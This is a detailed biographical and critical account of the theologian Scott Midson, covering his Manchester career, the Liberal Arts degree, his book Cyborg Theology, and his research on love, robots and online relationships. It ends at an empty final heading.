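# Scott Midson, theologian of technology at the University of Manchester: career and work

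## Education, posts and present role at Manchester

Scott Midson is a British theologian who studies how cyborgs, robots and artificial intelligence affect Christian ideas of the human being. He is Senior Lecturer in Liberal Arts and Digital Theology at the University of Manchester, according to the Lincoln Theological Institute's page *Scott Midson*, and directs the university's undergraduate degree in Liberal Arts. Digital theology is the theological study of digital technology and culture, and of how they change theology. The Lincoln Theological Institute (LTI) is Manchester's research centre for religion and society. Midson worked there as a postdoctoral researcher and remains a member. He came to Manchester as an undergraduate in 2007 and has studied and worked at the university since, apart from some teaching at the University of Chester.

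His starting point is theological anthropology, the study of what a human being is in relation to God and to other creatures. Its key text is Genesis 1:26-27, where God makes humankind in God's own image. Theologians call the teaching they draw from these verses *imago dei*, Latin for "image of God". In his doctoral thesis, *The Cyborg and the Human*, Midson (2015) notes that Christians have interpreted the phrase in various ways, but that it has broadly set human beings apart from and above other creatures.

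Posthumanism is a family of theories that question whether humans are separate from other beings and rank above them. On his University of Manchester profile, Midson says it concerns what it means to be human when technologies "are enhancing and possibly dehumanising us", and he includes comparisons with animals, nature and aliens as well as machines. Transhumanism, which is often grouped with posthumanism, is more a project than a critique. Its supporters want to use technology to improve or surpass the human being. Midson's thesis discusses transhumanism under the heading of "expansions" of the human and posthumanism under "limits".

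The cyborg, a being that joins organism and machine, appears in both camps. Midson took up the version developed by Donna Haraway, the American theorist whose "Cyborg Manifesto" first appeared in 1985. She also used the cyborg to represent how all people live entangled with technologies and other creatures.

### Degrees, 2007 to 2015

Midson took a BA in Religions and Theology in 2010, on the Religion and Society route, which included modules in anthropology and sociology. His dissertation looked at the links between atheist identities and the internet. He stayed on for an MA in Religion and Political Life, during which he first encountered posthumanism. His MA dissertation was about reality television and simulacra, a term in cultural theory for images that no longer refer back to any original. Midson connected this with imago dei, the idea that human beings are an image of God, which gave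 him reason to ask whether a "depthless culture" of images could still reflect God. His doctoral work on cyborgs grew out of this, and he later called it an alternative way of exploring imago dei.

He began the PhD in 2012 with public funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Council and a President's Doctoral Scholarship, which Manchester introduced that year. He worked for a time in the Graduate School of the School of Arts, Languages and Cultures. His supervisory team included Chris Shannahan, Susannah Cornwall and Kaye Mitchell, who read a full draft.

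Midson's main thesis supervisor was Peter Scott, who had also guided his earlier study at Manchester. Scott is Samuel Ferguson Professor of Applied Theology and director of the Lincoln Theological Institute (LTI). The institute's *Peter Manley Scott* lists his current fields as political theology and Christian social theology in interaction with Marxism. Midson adapted the thesis's only figure, a diagram of how humans, technology and nature relate, from Scott's book *Anti-Human Theology* (2010). In the thesis, which runs to just under 80,000 words, Midson asks whether theology can accommodate Haraway's cyborg.

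Midson began his PhD in 2012 and submitted his thesis no earlier than late summer 2015. In the acknowledgements, he says that the President's scholarship launched in 2012 "as I commenced my PhD", and he thanks people for their help over three years of research and writing. The title page is dated 2015, and he was still consulting a web source on 20 August that year. The author note to his article *Ex Anthropos* (2014) describes him as a doctoral student. The author note printed with *Cyborg Theology*, Reading Religion's review of his first book, wrongly gives 2012 as the year he obtained his PhD, probably because whoever wrote it mistook the first year of the doctorate for the last.

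### From research post to senior lectureship

After his doctorate, Midson joined the Lincoln Theological Institute (LTI) as a Postdoctoral Research Associate. He was lead researcher on "Living with and Loving Machines" (2016-19), a project that used the theological notion of love to think about people's relationships with technology. He held the associate post when his first book came out, as the Lincoln Theological Institute's *New book* (2017) records, and still held it in August 2018, when the Lincoln Theological Institute's *LTI research featured in 'The Conversation'* (2018) drew attention to a short essay of his.

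The author note with the mistaken doctoral date lists him in these years as Samuel Ferguson Research Assistant in the Department of Religions and Theology. Scott holds the Samuel Ferguson chair and runs the LTI, so this was most likely the same job under another name, or one that overlapped with it.

His next post, after the LTI one, was partly outside theology. An author note to an article on theological anthropology and cyberspace lists him as Lecturer in Liberal Arts. *Dr Scott Midson*, a profile from the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR), of which he is a fellow, describes him as a lecturer who has recently finished the LTI project and is "currently setting up" the Liberal Arts programme. The rank and the "currently" are out of date, but the profile lists a 2020 book among his publications, which dates the early work on the programme to around 2020. Manchester was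 advertising the degree for entry in 2022.

Midson later became Senior Lecturer, with "Digital Theology" added to "Liberal Arts" in the job title. The earlier lectureship's title had not mentioned theology, although Midson continued to publish in the field.

Midson's university profile lists him as Director of Liberal Arts and gives office hours for the first semester of 2025-26. Other parts of the profile are out of date. It still presents "Living with and Loving Machines" as his current project, years after the LTI's own end date. The University of Manchester's *Past events* shows that he was a contact for the Religions and Theology research seminar in 2024-25. The department's blog, Manchester Religions and Theology (2026), reported a talk he gave on 27 May 2026 about self-identity and robot doppelgängers, part of an interdisciplinary series on faces.

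### The Liberal Arts programme

Manchester's Liberal Arts degree has a small core of compulsory units and lets students choose most of the rest, whereas most English degrees commit them to one or two subjects from the start. It takes three years, or four with a placement or a year abroad. The university's programme guide sorts more than 500 optional modules into ten "thematic clusters", including "Bodies and beliefs" and "Ecology and environments", and an academic adviser helps each student choose. Students may also spend a third of the degree on a second subject and add its name to their degree title.

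The core begins with the purpose of the humanities. First-year students take a unit on research methods and another on major thinkers of the Western tradition, such as Freud, Marx and Fanon. In the second year they study rhetoric, from ancient Greece to "fake news", and hold formal debates. In a companion unit, "Arts & The City", they work with Manchester's museums and archives on subjects such as inequality, sexuality and protest.

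The final year includes a project in which a student does research for an organisation in the city and writes a report it can use. The guide lists this project as compulsory, but it has become optional in the University of Manchester's *BA Liberal Arts* unit list for 2026 entrants. At 40 credits, it is still the largest single unit on offer in the final year.

Midson coordinates the remaining first-year core unit, "Humanities in Public: The Politics and Value(s) of Knowledge". Over a ten-part syllabus, students ask how the humanities differ from the sciences, whether the humanities are really in "crisis", and what they offer to citizens. The reading list includes C. P. Snow's *The Two Cultures*, the classic complaint about the gulf between literary intellectuals and scientists. An eight-minute recorded interview counts for 60 per cent of the mark and a 1,000-word essay for 40 per cent. This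 balance is unusual for a humanities course, but sensible if the aim is to train people to explain the value of their subject to strangers.

At least some of the thinking behind the degree is close to Midson's own research. For the 2022 intake, the University of Manchester's *BA Liberal Arts / Course details* describes the degree as built on the concepts of morality, value, truth and "what it is to be human". The last is almost word for word the question of his thesis. "Humanities in Public" covers the posthumanities, the branch of the humanities that works from posthumanist ideas. But universities design degrees by committee, and rhetoric, research method and work with local institutions take up far more of the core than theology does. The degree resembles his research mainly in method. Midson argued in his thesis that no single discipline could contain the cyborg, and the degree he now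 runs is based on the premise that social and political problems also cross disciplines.

### Teaching, supervision and the roboticists

Outside the core units, Midson has taught secularisation, popular culture, Christian ethics, apocalypse and ecotheology (theology concerned with the natural world) at Manchester and Chester. He has supervised undergraduate and master's dissertations on topics including apocalyptic stories in video games, religious attitudes to the censorship of games, artificial intelligence and religious ethics, and religious approaches to transhumanism. He invites doctoral applications on technology and theology, posthumanism, transhumanism and digital religion.

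Charlotte Gargett, for example, began her doctoral project in 2023 under Midson and Holly Morse, with funding from Manchester's Humanities Doctoral Academy, according to the Lincoln Theological Institute's *Current PhD Students*. Her subject is the "fourth discontinuity", the historian Bruce Mazlish's term for the supposed break between humans and their machines. Mazlish argued that this break would have to be abandoned, just as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each removed a supposed break between humans and the rest of the world.

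Gargett asks why people find this so threatening. She attributes their reaction to the narcissism of a constructed figure she calls "Man", and to dominant readings of the Bible that have defended him. Her method uses the "rhizome", a post-structuralist model of thought that spreads sideways like a root system, with no hierarchy or fixed line of descent. Midson, her supervisor, has similar interests, and his thesis also began from a biblical story and its influence on ideas of the human. Gargett's sharper focus on "Man" makes her project more openly feminist.

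Midson also belongs to the Society for the Study of Theology, where he gave a paper on "Black Mirrors" in 2016. He speaks in schools as a university STEM Ambassador, according to Manchester Religions and Theology's *British Science Week, Theology* (2022).

Midson is also affiliated with the university's engineers. His profile includes a research project on which he is one of 79 co-investigators, with Angelo Cangelosi, Barry Lennox, Magnus Rattray and Hazel Taylor as principal investigators. The entry has no title, but it is probably an umbrella entry for the Manchester Centre for Robotics and AI or for the network from which the centre grew. Cangelosi and Lennox co-direct the centre, and most of the other names, including Midson's, also appear among its researchers in the University of Manchester's *Our people*.

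Midson's listing as one of 79 co-investigators is weak evidence of day-to-day collaboration, but his connection with Cangelosi predates it. In October 2018 both spoke at a Manchester church event with Pepper, a humanoid robot, as described in the Lincoln Theological Institute's *AI and the Common Good?* (2018). Cangelosi has since said, in the University of Manchester's *New year, new opportunities for robotics and AI at Manchester*, that the centre's knowledge came from across the university, including "the humanities and even theology".

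## The argument of Cyborg Theology and its critics

Midson's thesis and first book both start from a remark in Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" that the cyborg would not recognise the Garden of Eden. In Genesis, God makes the first humans in that garden, so many Christians look to Eden to explain what a human being is. Haraway's cyborg has no such birthplace and no lost innocence to recover. As Midson reads her, Haraway accuses Christians of anthropocentrism, the habit of treating human beings as the centre or measure of everything else, and of treating nature as a separate realm opposed to technology. He thinks theologians had answered neither charge adequately, and he tries to answer both without giving up Genesis.

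*Cyborg Theology* came out at the end of 2017, though its imprint date is 2018. The book makes largely the same argument as the thesis, but in a different order. The thesis opens with the cyborg and then turns to theology, while the book begins with the image of God and discusses the cyborg in its second part.

In both, Midson writes about "(hi)stories", spelled with brackets because he thinks stories become, over time, the histories people live by. This applies to films and myths as much as to factual records. His argument therefore depends on Eden having shaped how people think, including people who consider themselves secular, whether or not Eden existed or his readers believe in it.

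### Four kinds of cyborg

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the word "cyborg" in a 1960 article on space travel. They proposed fitting astronauts with devices that would regulate the body automatically, leaving the man inside "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Midson points out that this changes the astronaut's body but not his idea of himself. He writes the word as "cyb/org", with a slash, to show that the two halves never really join. He sees the same pattern in transhumanism, where technology extends a human self that stays in charge.

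Someone with a pacemaker or a transplanted organ is technically a cyborg, though hardly anyone would say so. Midson takes this as a sign of how easily we apply the label "human" to people whose bodies include technology. Doctors also distinguish therapy, which restores health, from enhancement, which goes beyond it. This distinction depends on a standard of health, but new technologies keep changing that standard, and any fixed one excludes some disabled people.

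In films the cyborg is usually an enemy, like the Terminator or the Borg in *Star Trek*, but Midson is more interested in the audience. Drawing on the media theorist Scott Bukatman, he argues that people watching a cyborg on a screen are involved with a machine too, and that it affects how they see themselves.

Haraway's cyborg is a mixture from the start, whereas all of these begin with a complete human being and add something. For Haraway, there never was a complete human being, since people have always depended on tools and other organisms. One of her examples is a chimpanzee with a telemetric implant.

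Midson uses the example of the chimpanzee to argue against the philosopher Andy Clark, who calls humans "natural-born cyborgs" because human minds have always relied on tools. Clark's position is close to Haraway's, but Midson thinks it makes tool use one more special feature of human nature and leaves no room for a nonhuman cyborg. Yet Midson notes that the first cyborg, which Clynes and Kline described, was a rodent fitted with an osmotic pump.

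### The Fall, and why people fear or love technology

In Christianity, the Fall is the first humans' disobedience in Eden and its consequences. For Augustine, the most influential early theologian on the subject, God made human nature good and the Fall damaged it. If Eden was perfect and had no machines, technology belongs to the damaged world. Midson finds this view in Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Reformed theologian. Ellul complained that technical specialisation had cut people off from each other and from nature, which implies that they were once connected.

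The same story can also lead people to embrace technology. If humans lost something in the Fall, perhaps they can use technology to recover it. Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher of science, hoped that knowledge would return humankind to Adam's original condition, and Midson finds a similar hope among transhumanists. So enthusiasts and pessimists disagree about technology but share the idea that human nature was fixed at the start.

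Midson prefers Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, who separated the "image" of God from the "likeness". On this reading, humans lost only the likeness in the Fall, and they grow back into it by how they live. Technology is then one of many things people can use well or badly. But Midson isn't satisfied with Irenaeus either, because the capacity for growth still belongs to humans in particular.

The historical evidence is thinner here than elsewhere in the thesis. Midson shows many parallels between Eden and modern attitudes, but these don't establish that one produced the other. He mentions in a footnote that fear of robots is much weaker in Japan, which fits his case, but Japan differs from Western countries in many ways besides religion. He also concedes that Augustine says little about technology. Some of what Augustine does say is praise, including for clothing, building and medicine.

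### Three accounts of the image of God

Genesis doesn't explain what the image of God is. Midson sorts the proposed explanations into three groups, as earlier writers on theology and technology had done.

On the substantive account, the image of God is something humans have, usually reason. Midson objects that theologians identified it by asking what animals lack, so the definition depends on exclusion. It also tends to exclude some humans, such as people with severe cognitive disabilities. Haraway's cyborg undermines this account most directly, because if humans are mixed throughout, they have no separate human part in which to locate the image.

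On the functional account, the image of God is something humans do. In Genesis 1:26 God gives them dominion over the animals, which many theologians now read as a duty of care. This account looks more promising for an age of technology because its standard is how people behave. Midson applies it to a study of highly automated dairy farms in Hokkaido, Japan, where the cows live attached to machines but the farms publicly present them as roaming freely. He argues that the functional account can't settle whether this is good stewardship, because humans end up judging their own performance. He also thinks it tacitly relies on the substantive account, since only a being already set above the others could receive such a task.

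Midson builds on the relational account, in which the image of God consists in relationship. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld defends this account on the ground that it assumes no essential difference between humans and other creatures. Midson likes this, but he warns that if two beings are already complete when they form a relationship, each already has an essence, which brings back the substantive account. To avoid this, the relations have to come first and make the beings what they are. He also takes up David Cunningham's observation that the Bible never denies the image of God to the rest of creation. Midson allows that it is significant that the Bible doesn't extend the image to other creatures, but he points out that after Genesis it says little about humans bearing the image either.

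Midson's criticism of the functional account seems too quick to me. People can have a duty because of the power they hold, without being a superior kind of being. A driver has duties to pedestrians because the driver has the car. Someone could defend stewardship this way and still accept most of what Midson says about mixture.

### Created co-creators and the problem with hybrids

Philip Hefner, an American Lutheran theologian, had already offered a way to fit technology into Christian thought. He calls human beings "created co-creators" because God made them and they take part in making what comes next. On this view, building machines is part of being a creature.

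In *Cyborg Theology*, Midson argues that Hefner's position is less relational than it sounds, because it treats creativity and autonomy as unique to human nature and technology as an expression of them. In the thesis, Midson also objects to Hefner's remark that humans are worth much more than birds and lilies, which Hefner makes while urging people to identify with these "lower kin". The objection is consistent, but it is partly an objection to the Gospels, since Hefner's wording echoes the Sermon on the Mount, in which Jesus tells his listeners that they are worth more than the birds.

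Midson wants to replace Hefner's view with a more thorough kind of hybridity, which he explains with a baking analogy. Chocolate chips mixed into a batter can still be picked out, but melted chocolate stirred through it can't. He calls the melted kind "(con)fusion". Most theologians who talk about hybrids have something like the chips in mind. Stephen Garner, for instance, treats the human being as a hybrid of body and soul, and Midson replies that both ingredients remain identifiable. He has the same doubt about theologians who call Christ a cyborg for having a divine and a human nature, because Haraway rejects separate natures altogether. Midson admits that the analogy is imperfect, since a recipe still starts from separate ingredients.

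He also borrows from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who argued in *We Have Never Been Modern* that modern people claim to keep nature and society apart while constantly producing mixtures of the two. Midson concludes that hybridity is nothing new and that recent technology has only made it harder to ignore.

Midson complains that Clark's "natural-born cyborg" merely gives the human being a new label, and the same complaint applies to any theory on which everything is a hybrid. Such a theory also gives little help in choosing between hybrids. One of Haraway's favourite examples is OncoMouse, a patented laboratory mouse that scientists engineered to develop cancer. Calling the mouse a hybrid doesn't settle whether it was right to make it. Midson sees the need for a way to judge hybrids, and in a footnote he agrees with Peter Scott that creatures have to tell good distributions of hybridity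 from bad ones. But he puts far more work into showing that boundaries are porous than into saying which hybrids to welcome.

### Cyborgs in the garden

Midson insists, against Haraway, that hybridity has to include Eden. If it began later, there was once a pure humanity, and every later mixture is a decline from it. Chapter 9 of his thesis sets out the ruptures and continuities between Eden and the cyborg, and asks whether we can see the first humans as cyborgs and how the serpent fits in. His earlier objections to other theologians are a good way to test both ideas.

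Adam is most obviously a hybrid in Genesis 2:7, where God forms him from dust and breathes life into him. However, a reader can still name the dust and the breath separately, and this is the kind of hybrid for which Midson criticises Garner.

Adam's dependence makes a better case. He comes out of the ground and lives by a breath that isn't his own. God puts him to work in the garden, and Midson counts this work among the continuities between Eden and the cyborg. God then declares that it isn't good for Adam to be alone. Adam is never complete by himself in the story. Midson also uses the theologian David Meconi's reading of Augustine, according to which even Augustine held that God created the first couple incomplete.

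Midson's argument is weakest on technology, because he accepts that Genesis describes none in Eden. The first thing the humans make is clothing from fig leaves, after they have eaten the fruit, which fits the association of technology with sin. So the first humans can be cyborgs in Haraway's figurative sense, as beings who exist only through their connections, but not in the sense that Clynes and Kline intended.

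The serpent looks like a cyborg for a different reason. It is an animal that talks, and the border between humans and animals is the first that Haraway crosses in her manifesto. She also compares the cyborg to a trickster, which is a fair description of the serpent. But Midson's reply to the biblical scholar Jennifer Koosed counts against this reading too. She points out that the Bible contains many such crossings, including talking animals, and he answers that they are isolated moments in a world that otherwise keeps its categories apart. The serpent's story supports him, since God curses it and sets lasting hostility between its offspring and the woman's. Christians have also long identified the serpent with the tempter, so calling it a cyborg might confirm the fear of technology that Midson wants to reduce.

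By these tests the humans are the stronger candidates. The serpent still supports Midson's case in one way, because it talks before anyone has disobeyed. The boundary between human and animal was already open in Eden, so the Fall can't have opened it.

If Eden never had a pure humanity, returning to it would not restore one. Haraway would then have less reason to reject the story, and transhumanists less reason to try to reach its ending through technology.

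### What the book proposes

Midson closes *Cyborg Theology* under three headings: cyborgisation, fabulation and implosion.

- **Cyborgisation** means starting from the systems in which people already live, with their devices, medicines and animals, instead of from a human being considered alone.
- **Fabulation** is a term Midson takes from the theologian Elaine Graham. It means telling alternative stories that show the familiar world could have been otherwise. Theologians can do this with Eden as well as with science fiction.
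- **Implosion** is Haraway's word for the way humans, machines and other organisms collapse into one another. For theologians it means not sorting the world into these categories before they begin.

The book also lists eight principles for later research, one of which is to give no group of beings priority over the rest. These are mostly instructions about how to approach a question, so a theologian deciding what to think about a particular technology would still have most of the work to do.

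### Animals as partners in Genesis 2

Midson (2018) extended the argument to animals in *Humus and Sky Gods*, which appeared online in the journal *Sophia* in August 2018 and responds to Haraway's later book *Staying with the Trouble*. By then Haraway had moved away from the cyborg and the posthuman, and preferred to call people "compost". She had also coined "Chthulucene", from Greek words for earth and new, as a name for a time in which species live and die together on a damaged planet. In the book she opposes the "sky god", a remote male creator in whose image men imagine themselves as the only real actors in the world.

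Midson replies with the second creation story. In Genesis 1, God makes humans last and gives them dominion. In Genesis 2, God makes Adam first, sees that he needs a helper and partner, and makes the animals. God makes Eve only when none of them proves suitable. Midson concedes that this is awkward for his argument, because Adam names the animals and finds them wanting, but he argues that God at least raises the possibility of partnership. Adam and the animals also come from the same ground, and the Hebrew for ground, *adamah*, is close to Adam's name. Haraway uses this etymology to argue that humans are creatures of the soil, so she borrows from the text she says she rejects.

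Midson's argument that humans and animals share an origin in the ground is strong, since Genesis 2 states this outright. His suggestion that animals also share the breath of life is weaker, because Genesis 2 mentions God's breath only for Adam, and Midson has to bring in a verse from Genesis 1 to extend it to the animals. That may be sound theology, but it blurs a difference between the two stories when his case depends on keeping them distinct.

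Midson disagrees with Haraway about God. He calls the sky god a straw man and says that she mistakes one bad reading of Genesis for the whole tradition. He accepts her account of kinship between species, which he describes as horizontal, but argues that it also needs a vertical relation to a creator. If God made every creature, humans are creatures among others. Haraway would presumably answer that she gets the same humility from the soil without God. Midson's best reply is the historical argument that if bad theology helped to produce anthropocentrism, as she believes, someone has to examine that theology.

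In his thesis, Midson had already disagreed with Haraway about animals, but on different grounds. Haraway had turned from cyborgs to "companion species" such as dogs and their owners, and Midson thought this kept the species too distinct and paid too little attention to technology. The 2018 article discusses machines much less.

### The reviews

Jeffrey Appel, who reviewed the book for Reading Religion in June 2018, praised Midson's relational reading of the image of God for removing the human being as the measure of all things. Haraway wrote the manifesto as a socialist and a feminist, and Appel's main reservation, which he considered minor, was that he found little in the book about what a political theology of the cyborg would look like.

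In his thesis, Midson quotes Haraway's attack on racist, male-dominated capitalism but spends most of his effort on the boundary between human and machine. He largely leaves gender aside, explaining in a footnote that the subject is big enough to be its own field and could be taken up in later studies. That is a reasonable way to limit a doctorate, but the narrow focus still seems a serious problem, because the question of which hybrids are good is partly about who owns them and who profits. OncoMouse is a commercial product, so a relational account of it is incomplete if it omits the company behind it.

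Technoccult's *Cyborg Theology and An Anthropology of Robots and AI* (2020), a blog review, compares Midson with the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson. Richardson argues that building machines in the human likeness devalues human beings and damages their relationships, so she wants a firmer distinction between humans and machines. The reviewer finds Midson's argument much stronger but faults both writers for neglecting disability studies. The reviewer says Midson refers to the field three times, mostly to remark that there is more to say.

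The thesis has the same weakness. Midson's discussion of patients depends on the claim that norms of health exclude disabled people, yet most of his sources on disability appear in footnotes. One of them, Sharon Betcher, argues that talk of prosthetics and cyborgs can hide a demand that every body be whole. Her argument directly challenges anyone who uses the cyborg as a hopeful figure, and Midson should have answered it more fully.

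Another complaint is that *Cyborg Theology* relies too heavily on Haraway and says too little about what should come next. The first point is hard to dispute, since the thesis has a list of eighteen abbreviations just for Haraway's works. But Midson does argue with her about Eden and companion species, and he keeps using the cyborg after she has largely abandoned it.

The second half of the complaint is also fair, and Midson's plan for the thesis partly explains the problem. He promised a set of suggestions for further work, and the closing section on a "theological cyborgology" takes up about four pages. *Humus and Sky Gods* partly answers the complaint, because in it Midson works through a single text and reaches a definite disagreement with Haraway. But he still describes his conclusions as suggestive, and he doesn't say what partnership with animals would require of a farmer or a laboratory.

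## Research on love, robots and online relationships

In *Cyborg Theology*, Midson argued that relationships make people what they are, but he said little about which relationships are good. His postdoctoral research was about love, which people normally associate with good relationships, and he applied the concept to machines.

### Living with and Loving Machines

Midson's project at the LTI was subtitled "Exploring Care, Risk, and Trust as Challenges for Technocultural Lifeworlds". The question, stated more plainly in his ISSR profile, is whether we should love machines and, if so, in what ways.

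According to the Lincoln Theological Institute's *Living with and Loving Machines*, Midson chose love as a subject partly because the word is provocative in discussions of technology. Theologians also use it for many kinds of relationship, from God's love to friendship, affection and partnership. He hoped that asking about love would make people less awed by technology and less anxious about it, so that they would use it more thoughtfully.

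The word "love" is so broad that it could seem to fit any attachment to a machine. Midson addressed this in a set of short films by taking one aspect of love at a time, as the University of Manchester's *Loving Machines* (2019) explains. The film about MiRo, a pet-like robot for the home, covers love as attachment. The film about Pepper, a robot that works in places such as shops and hospitals, covers care and the trust it requires. The separation is useful because fondness and reliance don't always occur together. Someone could rely on Pepper for directions, for example, without being fond of it.

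Midson showed the films at Manchester Cathedral in November 2019, and the University of Manchester announced a resource pack based on them for schools and churches. A year earlier he had brought a panel to the cathedral to discuss whether robots could relieve loneliness. The speakers worried about robots replacing people and about people treating machines as persons, according to the Lincoln Theological Institute's *Robots vs Loneliness* (2019).

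Midson had planned to look at education, food and manufacturing as well, but the films and the panel were mostly about companionship and care. The academic results ranged more widely. A 2020 author note lists articles in *Sophia* and the *Journal for Posthuman Studies* among the project's results, so *Humus and Sky Gods*, his article on animals, apparently came out of it too.

### Love, Technology and Theology

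The main academic result was *Love, Technology and Theology* (2020), a nine-chapter book that Midson edited for T&T Clark. He wrote the first and last chapters. Five of the seven other contributors worked at American institutions.

After Midson's introduction, the book has three parts:

- **Love and nonhumans.** Peter Scott writes about love for nature at a time when technology can substitute for it, Celia Deane-Drummond about animals, humans and tools in the distant past, and Anne Foerst about whether to love robots.
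- **Love and bodies.** Robert Song writes about sex robots and Amy Michelle DeBaets about technology in healthcare. Ron Cole-Turner compares Christian moral transformation with moral bioenhancement, the idea of making people morally better by biological means.
- **Love and societies.** Thomas Jay Oord asks whether technologies can promote overall wellbeing, and Midson writes about social media and the image of God.

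The subtitle of Midson's opening chapter uses three Greek words, *techne* (making), *agape* (self-giving love) and *eros* (desire), to introduce the book's main problem. People design technologies to satisfy their desires, whereas Christians say that God made the world out of generosity and continues to love it. God is also a maker in this account, so making can't be inherently opposed to love, although the contrast could suggest that technology is.

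Midson begins with the philosopher Don Ihde's remark that human existence is "technologically textured", which suggests that technology can shape people's lives without determining them. He then notes that in stories about murderous machines the real threat is often a company, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Technology also encourages people to imagine that they could become gods with more power.

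Midson objects that power is only part of what Christians mean by God. They also believe that God is perfectly loving, and some theologians put this love before his power, arguing that God limits his own power in order to have a relationship with creation. Midson cites Sven Wagner, who studied the theme of "playing God" in literature and found that the scientists in these stories want divine power but never divine love. Victor Frankenstein, for example, makes a living creature and then rejects it.

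Midson defines love as something that characterises relations between the self and others, whether those relations are real, idealised or imagined. By including imagined relations, he can study someone's feelings for a robot without first deciding whether the robot has any. But the definition also covers possessive and one-sided love, and Midson says that love expresses power dynamics. So love in general can't correct the misuse of power, although he seems to suggest that it can when he discusses Frankenstein. Only a particular kind of love could do that, and agape is the obvious candidate.

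Sex robots are a hard case for any account of love this broad. Song (2020), in *Desiring machines*, calls his subject "the sexbot paradox". His main title could refer either to machines that people desire or to machines that have desires. Sex robots are hard to defend as partners whether or not they have desires. If the robot has none, the relationship is one-sided, and its owner has at most an imagined lover. If it does have desires, it might be unwilling, so manufacturing it for sex would be very hard to justify, and nobody should own a robot that could love its owner.

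In a passage that booksellers print with *Love, Technology and Theology*, a reviewer for *Science & Christian Belief* thought the book could "open doors for future work in the field". The reviewer also valued its broad perspective and thought it would help in discussions with people who don't believe in God. Publishers pick such passages to sell books, so this is weak evidence of how critics received the book overall.

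### Robots as gods, creatures and priests

Midson had already written about the wish for divine power in *Robo-Theisms and Robot Theists* (2018), an article in the journal *Implicit Religion*. Robots can seem godlike because people imagine them as immortal or all-powerful. But people also make robots to serve human interests, which puts the makers in God's place. Religious critics call this hubris or idolatry, while others worry about what it means for the future of humanity.

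Midson suggests that people transfer their own ideas of God onto the machines they make, so how they talk about robots can show what they think God is like. They seem to associate God mostly with power, since a machine that was merely very kind would remind few people of God. This complicates Midson's reply to Haraway, published the same year, in which he called her remote, masterful "sky god" a straw man. Many people who talk about robots seem to have something like that god in mind, even if it may be a poor account of Christian theology.

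Midson also wants to know what a "posthuman theology" would be, and says people rarely ask this. He thinks it would both affirm and disrupt existing ideas of God.

His later work on robots in churches is more concrete. He introduced the wider subject in "Robots and Religion", a 2020 article for the journal *Dialogue*. *Posthuman Priests* (2022) then examined BlessU-2, a robot that blessed visitors at a church in Wittenberg in 2017. The Protestant Church of Hesse and Nassau used it to mark 500 years since the Reformation.

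BlessU-2's designers built it from the casing of a cash machine. Visitors choose one of four kinds of blessing on a touchscreen. The robot then raises its arms, lights up its palms and reads the blessing aloud. It can also print a copy. A church spokesman said passers-by were mostly curious and amused, while churchgoers were more critical.

Midson asks what this robot represents rather than whether a robot can be a priest. He compares it with a sixteenth-century mechanical monk, now at the Smithsonian, that moves its lips, lifts a cross and beats its chest. According to legend, a king commissioned the monk to fulfil his promise of a miracle in return for his son's recovery. Its makers hid the mechanism. Christians who thought of the universe as God's clockwork could see such a machine as a reminder of God's skill. By the nineteenth century, showmen were exhibiting automata at fairs, and audiences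 had come to admire the human inventor instead.

Midson also borrows a distinction between automata and robots from Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist of simulacra. Baudrillard thought that an automaton resembles a person but is obviously different, whereas a robot is an equivalent that can take a person's place. People who fear that BlessU-2 will replace the clergy are treating it as an equivalent. Midson argues that it can work by analogy, as the older automata did. It has no sophisticated AI, and its designers wanted it to start conversations about what a blessing is.

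The distinction works well for BlessU-2, which people are unlikely to mistake for a vicar. It would be harder to apply to a robot that could listen to a grieving person and reply sensibly. Midson deliberately avoids strict criteria for when a robot represents religion well, so a church considering such a machine would need to look elsewhere for advice. He does say that the danger begins when people treat the robot as equal to a priest or worship it.

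### Relationships online

During the pandemic, Midson and Karen O'Donnell, a theologian then at Sarum College in Salisbury, introduced a special issue of *Theology & Sexuality*. In *Rethinking relationships in cyberspace* (2020), they ask whether life online changes what a human being is or only gives people new ways to do what they have always done.

Midson and O'Donnell begin with the older idea of cyberspace as a separate world without bodies. The philosopher Michael Heim thought this world appealed to eros, a desire to escape the "meat" of the body and live in the mind. Some Christians agree that cyberspace is bodiless and object to it for that reason. Douglas Groothuis, for example, argues that the internet lacks the personal presence that is central to Christian life because Christians believe that God took a human body. Midson and O'Donnell find this concern intriguing, because Christians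 themselves have often distrusted the body.

They also think the idea of a separate online world is out of date, now that people carry on the same conversation online and in person, though they don't consider the two identical. The sociologist Barry Wellman said as early as 1992 that computer networks would support people's social lives through loose, far-reaching ties instead of small, close groups. Algorithms that remove unwelcome material from people's feeds may also reduce their contact with anyone different from them.

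Midson and O'Donnell distinguish relationality from relationships. Relationality is the connections, chosen or not, that make people who they are. Relationships are connections in which people actively take part, so they are easier to judge ethically. Paul Teusner, who writes about religion and cyborgs, asks whether people become cyborgs the moment they put a hand on a computer mouse. Haraway holds that they already are cyborgs, without having chosen it.

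On this view, the internet can't spoil a human nature that was previously free of technology, but it can still change the connections that form people. Midson and O'Donnell base this on the Trinity, the doctrine that God is three persons in relation: if God is relational, so are the humans made in God's image. They acknowledge an objection from theologians who think a fixed substance is needed to distinguish God from creation and humans from other creatures. But they respond mainly by citing other relational thinkers, which won't persuade anyone who doubts the relational approach.

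Midson and O'Donnell give clearer examples of harm: voice assistants reinforce ideas about gender, and algorithms used by courts and banks can discriminate by race. They argue that designers who start with a narrow idea of what a human is produce technologies that make it harder for people to treat each other humanely. They call their theory a toolkit and recommend neither embracing nor rejecting digital technology.

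Noreen Herzfeld is more definite in the same issue. In *Do We Image God On-Line* (2020), she asks whether online relationships are authentic, using four criteria from Karl Barth, the twentieth-century Swiss theologian: people look each other in the eye, speak to and hear each other, help each other, and do so gladly. She finds both opportunities and difficulties in social media.

Herzfeld's method, which uses Barth's four criteria, is better than Midson and O'Donnell's for judging a particular friendship. Someone worried about a friendship that takes place mostly by text message could apply the criteria immediately, whereas Midson and O'Donnell would first have that person think about how the phone and the app have shaped both friends. But two friends could meet all four criteria while the company that runs the app decides which of their messages each of them sees. Barth's first criterion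 also has to be read loosely, or it would rule out friendships between blind people.

Werrett (2024) notes in a review that Herzfeld later applied the same criteria to AI in the book *The artifice of intelligence*. A robot can already face someone, talk and fetch things, so the remaining question is whether it can do anything gladly.

### Robots designed for affection

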